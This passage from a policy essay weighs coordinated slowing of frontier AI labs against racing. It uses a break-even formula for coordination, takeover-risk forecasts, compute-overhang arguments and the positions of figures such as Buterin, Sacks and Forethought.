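Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offers a third position, which he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software, without giving one authority control over them. These defences would protect people from a careless lab or a criminal whether or not AI development slowed down, and would reduce the harm from an open-source model that nobody can withdraw after release.

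However, defensive technology may take longer to build and install than AI takes to improve. Ventilating millions of buildings would be slow, and filters wouldn't stop a superintelligence that had many other ways to cause harm. Buterin advocates decentralisation but recognised that defence might not be enough, and he would accept coordination in an emergency. In a 2025 follow-up, he suggested making AI's users liable for harm and, if that proved too weak, preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

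Some opponents of coordination value freedom as well as safety. Reece (2026) quotes a columnist at the technology newsletter Stratechery who finds a national or global regulatory regime on intelligence deeply off-putting and would rather take the risk: "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well." No estimate of risk can refute that preference. But it is a stronger objection to a worldwide ban with permanent monitoring than to audits of five companies, and people who don't share the preference would also bear the risk.

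### Could waiting make AI more dangerous?

During a pause, companies might keep buying chips and researchers might keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ended, labs could use all of these at once, and AI might improve much more abruptly than it would have without a pause. People call this a compute overhang, or a hardware overhang.

Under Gan's assumptions, labs would have 16 times as much computing power after a two-year pause, enough to make as much progress in three months as they used to make in a year. People would have had no practice with the systems in between. In the extreme case Bostrom describes, a pause might last until superintelligence could run on a home computer, where no government could control it.

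How much danger a sudden jump in progress adds depends on how danger grows with speed. In Gan's model, the danger from training rises in proportion to the pace of progress. If labs go four times as fast for a quarter of the time, the total danger is the same, so his results include no extra danger from a sudden jump. If danger instead grew with the square of the pace, it would be 16 times as high for a quarter of the time, and the total would be four times as high.

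If chips accumulated during a pause, labs could use them to sprint when it ended. That would be a good argument against a pause followed by a sprint, but also against racing now, because a race is fast too. A steady speed limit on AI development avoids both the sprint and the race. Governments could also limit new chips during a pause, keep a speed limit afterwards, or let labs use the extra chips to serve customers. Investors would probably buy fewer chips anyway if labs couldn't use them for training. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) uses the motto "smooth AI is fast AI" to present pacing as a way to go faster.

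A slowdown might also make better use of existing models. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the labs could use the time to reduce the overhangs that rapid progress has created, which gives them a strategic reason to support pacing even if their safety concerns are sincere. The public benefits of AI would also keep growing while new models were slowed, because businesses and hospitals can still find new uses for the models they have.

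Waiting also prolongs the danger from technology that already exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress can make a catastrophe less likely overall, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage. With ten such stages, each carrying a 0.5% yearly chance of disaster, the total risk is about 39% if each stage lasts ten years and about 22% if each lasts five. They also expect richer societies to spend more on safety. In a 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

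Their argument applies to an acceleration of all technology, including safety. An AI race could speed up capability much more than safety, leaving humanity less prepared at each stage. They also recognise an exception, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026): if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth makes the transition to new technology more dangerous. The safest speed is then somewhere between stopping and going as fast as possible.

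McAleese (2022) concludes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with the other dangers it could remove. Existing AI adds to those other dangers during a delay, because people can use it for cyberattacks or to help make weapons. In Gan's baseline, this extra exposure cancels only about a quarter of what a month of safety research achieves, but he assumes that the research works well. A government could reduce the exposure by restricting the most dangerous existing models, but it would lose some of their benefits and couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded.

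## How do the arguments add up to a bet?

Someone choosing between the two paths can start by comparing the probability of catastrophe in three cases: racing ($R$), coordination that works ($C$), and coordination that a government botches ($B$). A government could botch coordination by, for example, letting labs decide what counts as dangerous or slowing American labs just when China can overtake them.

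If $q$ is the chance that coordination works, the risk from coordinating is $qC+(1-q)B$. Coordinating is safer than racing when this is less than $R$, which means that

$$q>\frac{B-R}{B-C}$$

Coordination is worth attempting if its chance of success is greater than the danger a botched attempt would add to the race, divided by the difference in danger between a botched attempt and a good one. If a botched attempt would be no worse than racing, any chance of success is enough. A botched duty to publish test results would probably be no worse than racing, but a botched centralised project might be.

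| Racing ($R$) | Coordination works ($C$) | Coordination botched ($B$, assumed) | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 47% | 80% | 15% |
| 25% | 4% | 40% | 42% |
| 10% | 5% | 20% | 67% |

The values of $R$ and $C$ in the first two rows come from Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. All other values are illustrative, including every value of $B$, which nobody has measured.

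The first two rows also assume different rules. The 47% in the first row is for a rule that delays AI by at most 12 months, while the 4% in the second is for a rule with no time limit. Without the limit, $C$ in the first row would be 6% and the break-even chance would fall to 7%. With the limit, $C$ in the second row would be about 12% by the model's formulas, and the break-even chance would rise to 54%.

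### Why the bet gets harder when the danger is lower

In the 75% case, success removes 28 percentage points of risk and failure adds 5, so coordination is a good bet even if it usually fails. In the 10% case, success removes 5 points and failure adds 10, so success has to be at least twice as likely as failure. The odds have to be better in the 10% case because coordination can't remove more danger than the race creates, while a government can still add a lot of danger to a fairly safe situation.

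This pattern comes partly from the assumed values of $B$. If a botched attempt added 10 points in every case, the break-even chances would be 26%, 32% and 67%, which still rise as the danger falls. If it instead raised the existing danger by a fifth, they would be 35%, 19% and 29%, and the pattern would disappear.

The better assumption depends on how the government fails. A weak safety test that makes labs careless would probably do more harm the more dangerous AI is. A rule that gives a hostile government the lead could do great harm even if AI were easy to control. People who think AI is fairly safe but expect coordination to produce such a rule have the best reason to oppose it.

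Most people aren't certain which row is right. Suppose someone gives the 75% case a 20% chance of being right and the 10% case an 80% chance. On average, a botched attempt at coordination then adds 9 percentage points of risk, and a successful one removes 9.6. To break even, coordination needs a 48% chance of success, well below the 67% it needs for someone who is sure that the danger is low. So even someone who thinks the pessimists are probably wrong has to take their case seriously, because coordination could reduce the risk much more if they are right.

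### How dangerous is the race?

The estimates behind this table differ by a factor of ten or more. The 75% is AI Futures Project's example figure for a full-speed takeoff. Gan notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave the same figure for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong track records, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100. Gan reports that Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and found medians of 5 to 10%.

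The 25% and 75% estimates rest on different assumptions. Samotsvety's 11 forecasters raised their estimate from 25% to 38% when told to assume that AGI arrives by 2070 and to count any existential catastrophe it causes. The 75% also assumes a full-speed takeoff. If half of all possible futures contain a full-speed takeoff, and the risk in the other half is 10%, then an overall risk of 25% means a 40% risk at full speed. So Samotsvety's 25%, like the researchers' medians, is probably too low to use as $R$, even for someone who trusts the forecasters.

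The forecasters also disagreed with one another, with estimates of the chance of a takeover by 2100 ranging from 3% to 91.5%. They disagreed this much even though most of them had read the same long report on the subject and the group had discussed it over several weeks. The combined estimate was 14% among the five who, before joining the group, hadn't been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a major concern.

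Eli Lifland, who compiled the forecasts, gives surveys of AI experts little weight because most experts "don't think of it as their job" to predict what very powerful AI will do. That is a fair criticism, but people who do make it their job may have been unusually worried to begin with. Lifland's own estimate was 35%. He now works at the AI Futures Project, so its figure and Samotsvety's aren't fully independent. Samotsvety's forecasts date from September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and its members may have changed their minds since.

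These numbers are too imprecise to settle the bet, but they make it hard to justify being sure that the danger is negligible, or that it is overwhelming.

### What the formula leaves out

The table considers only the American labs. Axios quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Someone who agrees, and who thinks any pause would let China win, should treat even well-run coordination as worse than racing. The break-even chance is then above 100%, so coordination is a bad bet however competent the government is.

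Gan's model with a foreign rival gives a less extreme answer, and one of the few calculated values for $B$. If the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, the 12-month halt can represent success (a global risk of 29%) and the cap on monthly risk can represent failure (97%). Racing carries a risk of 80%, so the break-even chance of success is 25%. The AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. That would limit the damage from a mistake if American officials noticed in time and the law let them change course.

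Delay and power concentration also belong in the bet. If coordinating has some other cost, worth $d$ percentage points of catastrophe risk, the condition becomes

$$q>\frac{B-R+d}{B-C}$$

For a year's delay, $d$ could be about two points for someone who counts only people alive today, and close to zero for someone who gives later generations equal weight. For power concentration, $d$ might be five points if coordinating made a permanent dictatorship five points more likely and the two outcomes were equally bad. But a lab that won the race could also gain too much power, so $d$ has to measure the difference between the two paths, which could be negative.

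The calculation also leaves out a point in favour of coordination, which is that Congress can repeal a botched rule, while human extinction is permanent. If Congress repealed half of all botched rules before they did any harm, the average risk after a botched attempt would be halfway between $B$ and $R$. The next table shows how each change would affect the break-even chance.

| Racing risk | Formula alone | Two points for delay | Five points for power concentration | Half of botched rules repealed in time |
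|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15% | 21% | 30% | 8% |
| 25% | 42% | 47% | 56% | 26% |
| 10% | 67% | 80% | 100% | 50% |

These adjustments matter most when the danger is low. In the 10% case, a five-point increase in the risk of dictatorship would cancel the whole benefit of coordination, even if coordination were certain to succeed.

### Which mistakes could be undone?

It may be optimistic to assume that half of all bad rules would be repealed in time. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) warns that regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect". A takeoff might last only 18 months, and Congress could easily spend that long arguing over whether a rule had failed. An expiry date would help by ending the rule unless Congress renewed it, but the rule might then end at the most dangerous moment.

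A government that lets the labs race this year can also reverse that decision and limit them next year, when it knows more. It loses this option once an AI escapes human control or a lab becomes too powerful to regulate, and nobody knows when that would happen. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start by the time AI can do all of a lab's coding. It also warns that a government planning to wait until then might change its mind, or might not reach agreement until AI had passed more dangerous milestones.

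The fact that rules can be repealed is a much better argument for a compute limit with an end date than for a centralised project. A compute limit leaves the labs intact and able to speed up again. A centralised project might become powerful enough to prevent its own abolition, and the competing labs would no longer exist.

### Is it worth preparing to slow down?

A government can build the ability to slow AI down without using it. As thezvi notes, the labs' employees asked in July only for that ability.

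Preparation can make sense even for someone who would bet against coordination today. Take a sceptic who is 90% confident in the 10% case, gives the 75% case the remaining 10%, and thinks a government would succeed half the time. The overall risk is then:

- 16.5% if the labs race whatever happens.
- 17.6% if the government coordinates them now.
- 15.4% if the government prepares, finds out how dangerous AI is, and coordinates only if the danger is high.

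For this sceptic, coordinating now is worse than racing, but preparing is better than either. The benefit of preparing is only about one percentage point and depends on the evidence arriving in time. If officials had only an even chance of recognising the high danger before it was too late, the benefit would halve.

A government that can slow labs down might also be tempted to do so when it shouldn't. In this example, preparing would still be worthwhile as long as the government slowed the labs in no more than about half of the cases where the danger was low. That leaves a lot of room for bad judgment, but the calculation doesn't include the risk that officials use the same powers to punish a lab they dislike.

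Winter and Bullock make a broader case for preparing. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the capacity to regulate well later. Their case holds for people who expect very different futures. A government that suddenly decides to take over AI development will do better with trained staff and good information, and people who want to avoid a takeover need officials to have other options in an emergency. Hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so waiting until the danger is obvious could leave too little time.

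Some of this would place little burden on the labs. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. They also want to expand government testing of models and to protect whistleblowers who report serious dangers, even when no law has been broken.

They argue that the stakes justify a policy even if there is a 95% chance that the money spent on it is wasted. That reasoning works better for budgets, where the most a government can lose is the money, than for legal powers, which officials can use to do much more harm than the cost of creating them. A sceptic could therefore support reporting and testing but oppose giving an agency standing authority to stop a lab. But the government might then see a danger coming and have to wait for Congress before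 it could act.

The AI Futures Project's staff are split in a similar way. Their median estimates of when AI will fully automate coding range from 2027 to 2030. Some think it would clearly be good to start pacing aggressively today, while others expect little or no benefit from starting so early. But they all support trying a moderate version now, partly to learn how to do it. They suggest choosing auditors in advance and requiring labs to spend 5–20% of their compute on safety research.

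### What each side would have to believe

An employee who signed the letter only has to believe that the danger might turn out to be high, that the tools for slowing down would take too long to build if work began once everyone could see the danger, and that the government wouldn't misuse those tools too often. The employee doesn't have to think the danger is 75%, or that a slowdown should begin now.

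Working at a lab helps with only some of these judgments. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) rejects the charge that the letter's signatories secretly want regulatory capture or publicity for their products. He says everyone he knows who signed is sincere. If he is right, the letter is good evidence that informed people are worried. But AI researchers have no special knowledge of how well Congress or a federal agency would handle the problem, so their signatures are much stronger evidence about $R$ than about $q$.

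Some signatories also have a fairly mild slowdown in mind. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, who signed the letter, as wanting a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". That would delay AI's benefits less than a pause, but it would give safety researchers less time. Ball therefore has to believe that a little extra time would make a large difference.

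The companies have since asked for more. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. The companies' support makes a law more likely to pass, but it will also increase suspicion that the law would serve them.

Trump's adviser David Sacks accepts that labs may want to slow down but doesn't want the government to organise it. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he told the two companies in September that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. He opposed both an antitrust waiver, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and an approval process that would replace product liability. He thinks liability and market pressure already discipline them.

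Sacks could think AI is unsafe and still hold his position, because in Gan's model a perfect liability law would cut the risk from 75% to 33%, compared with 47% under a common rule limited to 12 months' delay. But he would have to believe that real courts could come close to this, that labs could trust one another without government checks, and that they could agree to stop without facing antitrust lawsuits, which are a risk of such agreements.

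Sacks seems to object partly to the scope of regulation. In October, a safety bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He feared that its threshold of $10^{25}$ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Winter and Bullock share the concern about fixed thresholds. They cite a vetoed California bill from 2024 that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Months later, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its leading system. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition as technology changes, which could exempt startups while still covering cheap but dangerous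 models, though Sacks would have to trust the agency.

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, so by the formula they should support coordination only if it is likely to work. They bet on regulating the harmful effects of racing between Western labs, which they think is "pretty feasible", but they bet against a centralised project because of the risk of dictatorship.

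They could be wrong about the second bet if regulation were very unlikely to restrain the labs, or if AI were much more dangerous than they think. They admit they haven't modelled the trade-off between the two risks. Both arrangements need a competent government, so someone who gives up on regulation because officials are incompetent has little reason to expect the same officials to do better with a project of their own.
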